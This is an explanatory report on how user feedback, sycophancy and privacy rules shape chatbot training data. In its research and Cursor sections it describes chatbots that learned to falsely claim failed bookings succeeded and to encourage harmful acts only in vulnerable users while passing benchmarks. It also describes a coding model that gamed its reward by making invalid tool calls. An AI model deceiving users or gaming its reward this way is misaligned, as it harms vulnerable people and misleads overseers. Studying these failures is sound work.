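New York Times reporting suggests that the warning was clearer than OpenAI's account implies. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it, according to the version of the story in Khaleej Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Both accounts may be true if the discussion took place outside the formal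 tests. Employees also said that users in the live test had been more likely to return to the new version each day, which would have made it harder to reject.

### Staff and users as judges of the update

Users' verdicts on the new version depended on which users were judging and when, so the episode does not show that staff are better judges than users. The users in the live test liked the new version. After the wider release, OpenAI's most vocal users did not, according to a New York Times report quoted in varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*. Those vocal users were not a representative sample either. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and most of them presumably never praised the update or complained about it in public.

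One explanation is that people enjoy a flattering answer when they get it but tire of flattery, or come to distrust it, after many conversations. OpenAI's first statement about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports this. In it, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not explain how it would measure this.

The live test was also a weak check on the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If users tended to give flattery a thumbs-up, this would have distorted both the training and one of the main measures used to judge it. Asking users some weeks later whether the advice had helped them would have been a more independent check.

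OpenAI's staff testers had the advantage of a different standard because they know the company's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. In Coyne's terms, they were extending the company's own judgment, and they didn't need to resemble users to notice that a model was breaking a written rule. They would have been less reliable at predicting which of two acceptable tones users prefer.

A single incident also can't show how often testers are right. This one became well known because the testers' doubts proved justified, and a successful launch that testers had doubted would have attracted little attention. OpenAI could measure its testers' reliability by recording their predictions before every update and comparing them with what users say months later.

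### When a few users reward harmful answers

Average user feedback can hide serious harm to a small group, and a model may learn to treat that group differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users because testing on real people would have been expensive and could have harmed them.

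The team had a small Llama model chat with users simulated by language models. Another prompt generated each simulated user's rating. The team trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version. The training method uses single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up data, where users don't compare two answers to the same prompt.

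Users in the conversations sought therapy-like support, tried to book a ticket, were deciding whether to do something harmful, or asked about politics. In the booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or become violent, because the simulated users rewarded support for whatever they wanted to do.

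At first, all the simulated users rewarded such answers. For the therapy-like conversations, the team then reduced that share to 2%, while the other 98% rewarded sensible advice. Background text at the start of each conversation described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving the others appropriate advice. It still did so when the team removed the explicit description of gullibility, so it could rely on other cues.

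Training favors giving each group what it rewards because this earns the most approval. If the chatbot gives everyone sensible advice, 98% of users approve, and if it encourages everyone's harmful wishes, only 2% do, but tailoring its answers to each group raises approval to 100%. In a live test, this would look like a small improvement over sensible advice for everyone.

A perfectly representative sample of users would not prevent this, because the 2% are part of the target population and their reactions count like anyone else's. Brodkey and colleagues' method for serving each group well relies on knowing which group a user belongs to, and a model can use the same knowledge to mislead people whose immediate reactions are a poor guide to their interests.

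The usual safeguards worked only partly. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding existing safety data built from preference comparisons, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, and it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings. However, the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

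Contractors are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the particular person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on contractors in general. Williams and colleagues note an exception for contractors who chat with the model themselves, since they may reveal something about their character. Some annotators for Meta's social chatbots worked this way.

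These simulations are better evidence of what training can do than of how often it happens. Real vulnerable people may not rate harmful advice as reliably as simulated ones, and a chatbot may not know enough to identify them. Memory makes identifying them more plausible because it gives the model information from earlier conversations. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

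### What OpenAI has changed since

After the incident, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, even when a live test with users looks good. It also added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. For some updates, it planned an opt-in phase in which users could try a model early and comment on it. This would give OpenAI more detailed feedback, but people who volunteer to test software are probably more experienced and enthusiastic than other users.

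OpenAI later retired GPT-4o. The company says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI consulted 170 mental-health professionals in 2025 and more than 80 licensed experts more recently. They helped the company create a test of whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognizes an emergency and encourages people to seek human help. For people in distress, this replaces the user's immediate reaction with an expert's judgment of what would help.

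OpenAI reports that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of answers in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Outside researchers have also found improvements. A study by academics at King's College London and City University of New York found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce beliefs that might be delusional. None of these results shows how much of the improvement came from changing how OpenAI used thumbs-up data.

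OpenAI also pays people to judge answers to real users' requests. Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, a Vietnamese newspaper article about an investigation by the technology site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of contractors work out what the user wanted and rate ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7. Their guidelines penalize excessive flattery, unsuitable emoji and any suggestion that ChatGPT has human experiences. One worker in North America, who earned more than $50 an hour, said the guidelines changed often and were sometimes hard to reconcile. A contractor who follows such rules can mark down flattery that the user enjoyed, so the ratings partly reflect OpenAI's standard and are weaker evidence of what users like.

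### Accepted and rejected code

Code editors can collect a more complete signal. The Tab feature in Cursor's editor suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the underlying model on whether people accept its suggestions. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can release a new version and collect data on it within two hours.

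The training also teaches the model when to suggest nothing. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion.

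According to Cursor, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. These are the vendor's own figures, but the improvement is plausible. It would have been hard to achieve with contractors' feedback, because contractors can judge whether a suggestion is correct but don't know what the programmer was about to type.

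Unlike hearts, acceptance data don't depend on a small minority who like to give feedback, because nearly everyone who sees a suggestion either accepts it or doesn't in the course of their ordinary work. People who write the most code still contribute the most data. Someone may also accept a suggestion without reading it carefully, or discover a week later that it contained a bug.

Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release a retrained version as often as every five hours. Cursor tracks how users respond to the model's work, including whether its edits remain in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In a live test, lasting edits rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.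 These are Cursor's own figures, given without margins of error. The new version was also about 10% faster, and the speed alone may have pleased users.

Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor collected its data. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples did not receive a bad reward. This created a selection bias in the training data, which Cursor fixed by counting invalid requests as failures.

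In another case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user for clarification, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Rewards based on users' reactions can therefore produce too many questions or too few, as Meta's hearts did, depending on which actions the developer counts.

They expect that as coding agents take on longer tasks, users will give feedback less often but will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This would reduce the problem that *RLHS* describes, in which people judge an answer before they know how it turned out. The developer would also get fewer judgments from each user, so it would need more users to learn as much about what its customers want.

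## Company policies that decide which users' data reach training

A live product collects reactions from far more people than any contractor workforce includes, but its developer doesn't train on all of those reactions. The developer's terms exclude some customers automatically, let others opt out, and make exceptions for particular conversations. These rules determine which data researchers can choose from.

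### What six companies permit themselves

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the terms of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. For each company's chatbot, they started with the main privacy policy and followed its links. They also opened a new account and collected the documents linked from the sign-up process, the chat window and the settings. This gave them 28 documents, six of them for OpenAI.

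The researchers labelled passages by hand according to what they permitted, such as collecting, keeping or sharing data. They took their categories mainly from California's consumer privacy law and added new ones for practices specific to language models, such as training on chats. A second team member checked each person's labels.

The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policies don't mention AI training. For Amazon, they relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot that the company may review and keep users' interactions to improve its AI models. Several other companies write only that they "may" use chats, which the researchers count as using them unless the company rules it out. This reading is sensible for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it makes the finding less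 useful as a description of the training data.

According to the paper, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely, and four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. One of the four is Google, which trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the team inferred the practice because the companies accept users aged 13 and over and don't describe any separate treatment for teenagers. The paper is inconsistent about Amazon, which is listed in its summary table as not allowing accounts for teenagers. Microsoft accepted teenagers but stated that it didn't train on their chats, and Anthropic accepted only adults.

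A company's policy may permit much more than the company does. For example, a company that reserves the right to train on every chat may use only a small, filtered sample. A policy can also omit something the company does. King and colleagues found no clear statement in OpenAI's policies that it trained on user feedback, although OpenAI had just explained that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

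### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if the user opted in, apart from exceptions such as chats flagged for safety. It announced the end of this rule on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. The new terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions in Claude Code on those plans. They don't cover Claude for Work, the government and education versions, or companies that use Claude through the API.

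Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to accept the terms and decide whether Anthropic could train on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users choose when they sign up, and anyone can change the setting later. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user agrees to training and for 30 days if the user declines. It keeps feedback on Claude's answers for five years. The setting applies only to new chats and old ones that the user resumes, so other old chats are not used for training.

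Anthropic describes the change as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now use the data unless the user turns the setting off. Both descriptions are fair, but more people probably decline when everyone has to answer a question than when they would have to look for a setting in a menu.

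The change reduced users' privacy but probably made the data more representative of consumers. Under the old rule, the sample consisted mostly of volunteers, so it depended on who chose to volunteer. If 80% of users allow training, the missing 20% can still distort the sample, but by much less than the missing 95% could if only 5% volunteered.

Keeping chats for five years also gives Anthropic more data, though older chats may represent users it no longer has. The gender balance of ChatGPT's users, for example, changed substantially in less than three years. A developer that pooled several years of chats without accounting for their dates would give too much influence to its early users.

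### The terms compared

The main chatbots now have broadly similar terms. The table draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, both as of the second half of 2026, and on Anthropic's 2025 terms, including *Is my data used for model training*. For Meta, it combines the company's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025, updated March 2026) with Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024). A blank cell means the information is unknown.

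| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) | Anthropic (Claude) | Meta (Meta AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company train on consumers' chats? | Yes, by default | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Yes, unless the user declines | Yes, by default |
| How can users opt out? | In the settings or through a privacy portal | Turn off "Keep activity" | At sign-up or in the settings | Objection form in the EU; in 2024, no opt-out outside Europe and Brazil |
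| Business accounts | Excluded unless the organization opts in | Different terms may apply | Excluded | |
| Temporary chats | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | |
| What does giving feedback share? | The whole conversation, even after opting out | The last 24 hours of chats, even with "Keep activity" off | The whole conversation, even after opting out | |

In November 2024, Google's equivalent of "Keep activity" was on by default for adults, while users under 18 had to turn it on themselves. OpenAI's default applies to users on the free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that users of Meta's platforms still could not opt out.

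Microsoft's 2025 terms were stricter in some ways. King and colleagues found that Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files and promised to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details before training.

Google says that human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read some Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses for training. As with InstructGPT, these suggestions are demonstrations that paid reviewers write in response to users' real prompts. A user who turns off "Keep activity" therefore also stops these reviewers from seeing future requests, though Google may still have people review chats for safety.

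### The exception for feedback

If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training gives feedback on an answer, such as a thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on that whole conversation, but not on conversations without feedback. People who opt out appear in the data only when an answer pleased or annoyed them enough to react. Wheeler notes that Anthropic may also use chats from people who have opted out if it has flagged those chats for safety review. A developer that treated these chats as typical would overestimate how emotional and dangerous people who opt out are.

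The exception also means opting out affects some kinds of feedback more than others. People who opt out can still appear in a dataset of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because pressing the button shares the conversation anyway. But opting out removes most of their implicit feedback, such as the rephrased requests that Liu and colleagues found in ordinary conversations. A developer that switches from buttons to implicit feedback would get feedback from many people who never press a button, but lose most of what it learned from people who opted out.

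Users may not know about the exception. OpenAI explains it in its help centre, but the version of the policy on its main website, updated on 13 March 2026, describes how to opt out without mentioning it. Users who learn of the exception may, to protect their privacy, stop pressing the buttons, and then their feedback is lost too.

### How the terms have changed

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 companies in five countries, up to August 2025. The researchers used software to match each sentence with the most similar one in the previous version, then classified the resulting 3,463 additions, deletions and changes.

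Companies have tended to widen the range of data they may train on, while explaining more about it. In 2023, the French developer Mistral replaced a statement that it did not collect private or customer data with a description of the data it collects. It later promised to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to remove identifying details before training, then deleted the promise in May 2025. OpenAI added information about training and opting out after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023.

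Policy changes often coincided with a product launch, while those that followed a regulator's action tended to come later. Tao and colleagues call these correlations. Their collection omits the main privacy policies of Google and Meta, which cover far more than AI, and its latest Anthropic policy dates from May 2025, before Anthropic switched to opt-out.

Companies' rules on feedback may be similar partly because they copy one another. Tao and colleagues suspect that xAI, the developer of Grok, and the Chinese company Alibaba both adapted Anthropic's wording on feedback. In October 2024, xAI's passage about training on users' feedback was nearly identical to one in Anthropic's policy of March 2023. Under another borrowed passage, the company stores the related conversation when a user rates an answer. If companies copy such passages, the rule that brings a whole conversation into the data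 may sometimes come more from a convenient legal template than from a decision about what training needs.

The policies have also become harder to read. They averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than ordinary software policies in 2019, and in 2025 about three-quarters of their sentences contained a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes". People who understand the terms can opt out more easily, so those who opt out may be better educated or more experienced with software than those who stay, as well as more concerned about privacy.

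### Who is missing from the data

Opting out can change the mix of users in a dataset. Suppose a chatbot has 100 consumer users, 10 of whom discuss their health with it. If 60% of those 10 opt out, 4 remain. If 20% of the other 90 opt out, 72 remain. People who discuss their health then make up 4 of the 76 people in the data, or 5.3%, instead of 10%. If the chatbot also has 50 business users and the company excludes their accounts, a third of all its users supply no data because of that exclusion alone.

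Reweighting the four remaining health users would work only if they resemble the six who left. Suppose the six have serious illnesses and prefer a blunt answer to a reassuring one 80% of the time, while the four have minor complaints and prefer the blunt answer 30% of the time. All ten users together would prefer the blunt answer in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% of comparisons, but the remaining data would show only 30%. Giving the four more weight would restore health's share of the dataset, but the data would still favor the reassuring answer.

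Temporary chats can have the same effect even if nobody opts out. Suppose 10 of every 100 chats are about health, and users make half of those temporary. Five of the remaining 95 are then about health, which is again 5.3%. Every user is still in the sample, so the sample's demographics would match those of all users. To find that health chats are underrepresented, the developer would have to compare topics, and it may not be allowed to analyse the temporary chats for that purpose.

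People can also leave things out of the chats they share. Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The tenant who wants help writing an email to her landlord might therefore not mention that she is behind on the rent. Her chat would then reach the training data without the fact that explains her choice.

Removing sensitive details afterwards creates a similar problem. King and colleagues recommend that developers filter personal information, including health data, out of chats by default. This would protect users if someone stole the data or a model repeated it. But someone with kidney disease might ask whether a painkiller is safe and give a thumbs-up to a warning against it. If the filter deletes the mention of kidney disease, the record shows a user who liked being warned against an ordinary painkiller. A reward model trained on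 many such records could learn to favour warnings that most people don't need.

The exclusion of business accounts is easier to see, but weighting can't correct it. People do some work in consumer accounts, but those working in a company's account may have different needs, such as following its house style or handling its internal documents. OpenAI's current default would have excluded most of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data, because they came from its API customers. API customers can still opt in, for instance by giving feedback on the Playground test page.

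The excluded group depends on the company. Tao and colleagues found that Mistral trained on chats from users of its free service but not from paying customers. Meta's European users can object to training, while most others apparently can't, so a German who worries about privacy can leave the sample but an American with the same worries stays in. If Germans and Americans in Meta's data gave different feedback, part of the difference could come from who was able to leave.

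### How many people opt out

None of these developers appears to have published its opt-out rate, so the numbers in the example can't be checked against real ones. The best available figure comes from a survey, cited by Tao and colleagues, of 211 chatbot users living in the UK and recruited through an online research platform. Of these users, 7% said they had opted out of training, and only 29% said they had known that they could.

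A low opt-out rate limits how far a large group's share of the data can fall, but a small group can still lose most or all of its share. If 7% of all users opt out, a group that makes up 10% of users could make up anywhere from 3.2% of the people in the data, if everyone who opts out belongs to it, to 10.8%, if none of them do. A group that makes up 5% of users could disappear from the data entirely.

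The rate may also be low because people don't know they have a choice. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu et al., 2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive. If many of these people would opt out when asked directly, as Anthropic now asks its users, the 7% rate is a poor guide to how many Claude users opt out.

A developer can partly measure how opt-outs affect the makeup of its training data without reading anyone's chats. It knows which accounts have opted out, and usually their country, plan and frequency of use. Publishing opt-out rates for each of these groups would show which ones are underrepresented. It would not show whether the people who opted out would have judged the answers differently, which is harder to determine.

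## Laws on training with users' and workers' data

Some of the exclusions in companies' terms exist because of the law, and others are the companies' own choice. The European Union, the United States and China all let developers train on users' chats and reactions, but under different conditions. These depend largely on what the user wrote about in the EU and China, and more on what the company promised and how old the user is in the United States. Developers can use contractors' answers more easily, though the law limits what developers may learn about the contractors.

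### The EU's rules on users' chats

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including chats stored under a user's account and the thumbs-up ratings they give. A developer needs one of six legal bases to train on this data, two of which are realistic for feedback. The first is consent, which users must give beforehand and can withdraw, so the sample contains only people who agreed. The second is legitimate interest, which doesn't require the developer to ask first but does require it to justify the use and let people object. The sample then includes everyone who didn't object.

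The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that legitimate interest can cover AI training if the developer passes three steps:

1. The developer has a lawful, clearly defined and real interest. Building a chatbot that assists users can qualify.
2. The data are necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the purpose just as well.
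3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the developer's interest.

Under the second step, it matters legally whether contractors can replace users. The EDPB doesn't discuss contractors, but it considers personal data unnecessary if the developer could reach the same goal with a model that doesn't use any. By the same reasoning, a developer that could get equally good results from contractors, who know what their answers are for, would struggle to justify using private chats. Developers have better evidence that they need users' prompts than that they need users' ratings. BlenderBot 3's safety classifier missed problems that appeared only in real conversations, whereas Meta learned little from users' likes about which messages were good.

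The third step depends partly on what users expect. According to the EDPB, users cannot be assumed to reasonably expect a practice just because a privacy policy mentions it. It also matters whether the company uses the data to adapt the service for one person or change it for everyone. Someone who corrects a chatbot probably expects a better answer, but may not expect the correction to affect the answers other people get.

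Developers can strengthen their case with safeguards, such as replacing real names with fake ones or preventing anyone from combining records about the same person. The second safeguard removes useful statistical information, because two linked comparisons from each person can reveal how widely people differ. The EDPB accepts that this safeguard may be unsuitable when a developer shows a reasonable need for different data about one individual. A developer that wants to keep a persistent code for each user should therefore document why it needs one.

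The GDPR's purpose limitation rule also restricts companies from reusing data for purposes incompatible with the one they collected it for. If a company told users that it stored their chats only so they could reread them, it would have trouble justifying training on those chats later. The rule therefore favours training on recent chats, written under terms that mention training.

A user can object to processing based on legitimate interests for reasons connected with their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. In many cases users can also have their data erased. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, explain that retraining without the data is the only certain way to remove it from a finished model. An objection is therefore more likely to change the sample for the next model than for the current one.

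A developer that handles personal data for a business customer is usually a "processor" under the GDPR, so it may use the data only as the customer instructs. It would need its own legal basis to train on the data for its own purposes. This partly explains why the big developers exclude business accounts from training by default, although they also have commercial reasons.

### Health and other sensitive subjects

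The GDPR has stricter rules for data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, and for genetic data and biometric data used for identification. A company needs a specific exception to use such data, and legitimate interest isn't one. For private chats, explicit consent is the most realistic exception. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rule applies to the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item.

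Suppose 10 of every 100 chats mention the user's health. The developer gets explicit consent for 2 of them, and users object to training on 9 of the other 90. Health chats then make up 2 of the 83 left for training, or 2.4%, down from 10%. The developer could instead delete the sensitive details and keep the chats, but the remaining text can be misleading, as in the earlier example of the user with kidney disease.

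Users also write about other people. If a woman asks how to care for her father, who has dementia, her consent doesn't cover his health data. A developer that follows the rule strictly would have to remove the details about him or leave out the chat. People who care for relatives could therefore be underrepresented even if they all agreed to training.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The amendments to the AI Act were adopted on 29 June 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*), but those to the GDPR are still proposals. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on the GDPR amendments on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament is expected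 to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), which cites the news site netzpolitik.org. Negotiations on the final text can begin only after that.

The table compares the current rules with the two proposals.

| Issue | Current GDPR | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest as a basis for AI training | Possible, case by case | Stated expressly | Stated expressly, but developing AI is not in itself a legitimate interest |
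| Right to object | For reasons connected with the person's situation | Unconditional | As in the current GDPR |
| Sensitive data in AI development | Only under existing exceptions, such as explicit consent | New exception | New exception, but not for data people give to the AI system while using it |
| Data with names replaced by codes | May still be personal data | Not personal for an organization that can't identify the people | Keeps the definition of personal data and clarifies how it applies |

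European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* describes how the provision on legitimate interest changed during the Council's negotiations. The Cypriot presidency kept it in February 2026 but moved it to a recital, an explanatory passage, in May. The Irish presidency restored it as Article 88 bis in September.

Critics and supporters disagree about how far this article would go. noyb's *AI*, a statement from an Austrian privacy group, seems to exaggerate in claiming that the article would make processing in the context of AI automatically lawful, even for chats people wrote decades ago. According to TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI*, developing or running an AI system is not enough under the text to establish a legitimate interest. A company would still have to explain why it needs the data, what alternatives it considered and how the use affects people.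 But noyb is right that the safeguards the Council added would apply even if the article didn't mention them.

European Law Blog raises the more modest concern that regulators may become less demanding in assessing necessity and the balance of interests if the law explicitly names legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training. The blog also objects that Article 88 bis covers both the development and the "operation" of AI systems. The article would therefore apply to people whose data went into building a model and to people who use the finished product, although the two groups have different expectations and face different risks.

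The exception for sensitive data may matter more for feedback. It covers sensitive details that remain in a developer's data, but a draft from May excluded information from prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The October text of the recital also excludes data that people provide to an AI system while using it. A developer might therefore be able to keep a stranger's description of an illness from a scraped web page, but not a user's message describing the same illness. This exclusion protects what people say in confidence, but it means the proposal would do little to bring health chats into the feedback data.

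The Council's version of the right to object could keep more people in the sample than the Commission's, since it would require users to give reasons. The difference may be small in practice, because several big chatbots already let users turn off training without giving a reason.

### European cases

Regulators and courts have so far dealt mostly with other kinds of training data. King and Saade cite two prominent cases. Italy's privacy regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI has contested the fine, so it is weak evidence of what the law requires. In August 2024, X agreed not to train its Grok chatbot on some of its EU users' data after Ireland's privacy regulator took the company to court. The Irish regulator opened a wider investigation of X in April 2025.

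Meta did better in Germany, where the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused in May 2025 to stop it from training on adults' public posts. The court accepted in preliminary proceedings that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. The X and Meta cases mainly concerned posts that anyone could read. Training on private chats is harder to justify because people expect more confidentiality, though users can more easily see which company holds their data and how to object.

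### What training summaries disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. Developers use the Commission's template to report whether they trained on users' interactions with the model and whether they used data from their other products. They also give a general description of those products.

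The template doesn't cover how many users contributed, where they live, what they talked about or how many opted out. So even if a summary shows that a developer trained on users' data, it may not help readers judge whether those users were representative.

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. King and Saade describe the resulting reports as short and vague, and note that the law has no specific enforcement provisions. Regulators could make such summaries more useful by asking companies for the opt-out rate by country and the shares of feedback that come from contractors, from staff and from users. Companies could report these figures without revealing anyone's chats.

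### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and King and Saade report that efforts to agree on one are deadlocked. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 its staff warned that a company may be breaking the law if it quietly changes its terms so it can train AI on data it has already collected.

The FTC can also make a company delete the models it trained. It obtained such orders against Everalbum, a photo app that had misled users about face recognition, and WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. King and Saade think the FTC could apply the same remedy if a developer collected data directly from users and then used it in ways the developer hadn't specified at the time.

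As in the EU, old chats are therefore riskier to use than new ones. When Anthropic changed its terms in 2025, it avoided the problem the FTC described by asking existing users to choose whether to allow training on their chats and by leaving out old chats unless users resumed them.

California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see and delete their data and opt out of its sale. It also requires companies to keep their use of data proportionate to the purpose they collected it for. But a company that trains its own model on its users' chats isn't necessarily selling those chats, so Californians have no general right to opt out of such training. The law probably removes much less feedback from the sample than companies' opt-out settings do.

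The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gives children under 13 stronger protection. Services aimed at children, and services that know a user is a child, must get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect the child's personal information. Updated rules, which companies had to follow by April 2026, require separate consent before a service gives a child's data to another company for AI training.

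In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had violated COPPA by keeping recordings of children talking to its Alexa assistant. The FTC pointed out that the recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. Adult contractors could not have supplied the same data, though Amazon could have asked parents for permission or paid families to take part in a study. COPPA doesn't cover teenagers aged 13 to 17, so state law and company policy have more influence on whether their chats are used for training.

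The federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers hospitals, doctors, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It usually doesn't cover what people tell a consumer chatbot about their own illnesses. But if a doctor asks about a patient's illness through a hospital's account, HIPAA restricts what the chatbot's developer can do with the patient's details.

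American training data can therefore include many patients' questions but few doctors' questions about real patients. To learn which answers doctors find useful, a developer may have to hire doctors as contractors and give them invented cases, or real cases with identifying details removed. These doctors can judge whether an answer is medically sound, but they won't have a patient waiting, and they will know only the medical history included in the case description.

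### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law has no equivalent of legitimate interest, so developers depend more on consent. For sensitive information they need separate consent, which means they must ask about that use specifically instead of including it in their general terms. Sensitive information includes health, religious beliefs, financial accounts, location tracking and all data about children under 14.

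China's technical standards for generative AI call for an easy way to opt out of having ordinary chats used for training, such as a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. The default for these chats can therefore resemble the one American companies use, but a stricter rule applies to sensitive subjects.

Services that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions, have had their own rules since 15 July 2026. Regulators' December 2025 draft required providers to get separate consent before training on users' conversations. The general privacy law requires separate consent for sensitive information in those conversations regardless of these rules.

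Such a requirement could partly correct the imbalance at Meta AI, where users left hearts disproportionately often in companionship chats. But it would make the remaining companionship chats less representative if the users who agreed were unusually attached to the chatbot.

### Asking contractors who they are

Contractors produce feedback for pay, so a developer can tell them beforehand how it will use their answers. In the EU, a developer can rely less on consent from its own employees, because they may not feel free to refuse. Employers usually need another legal basis, such as legitimate interest.

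The harder legal problem is finding out whether the raters are representative. The GDPR treats age, gender, education and country as ordinary personal data, but ethnicity, religion and political opinions as sensitive. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* notes that the sensitive list also includes sexual orientation but does not explicitly mention gender identity. A developer can therefore balance a panel by age and gender fairly easily, but will usually need explicit consent to record the raters' political opinions. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, political views produced the largest of the three demographic differences.

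Raters must be able to refuse such questions, and refusals make reweighting less precise. In the earlier example with 80 raters from group A and 20 from group B, reweighting left an effective sample size of 64. If 72 members of A but only 10 of B state their group, the developer can reweight only 82 people, and the effective sample size falls to about 35.

InstructGPT's contractors filled in a voluntary, anonymous survey, which protected their privacy but meant that researchers couldn't link anyone's traits to their ratings. PRISM linked the two because its participants had joined a research study and agreed to answer questions about themselves. Commercial developers could do the same with a separate panel of paid volunteers, so that contractors wouldn't have to give sensitive information to keep their jobs.

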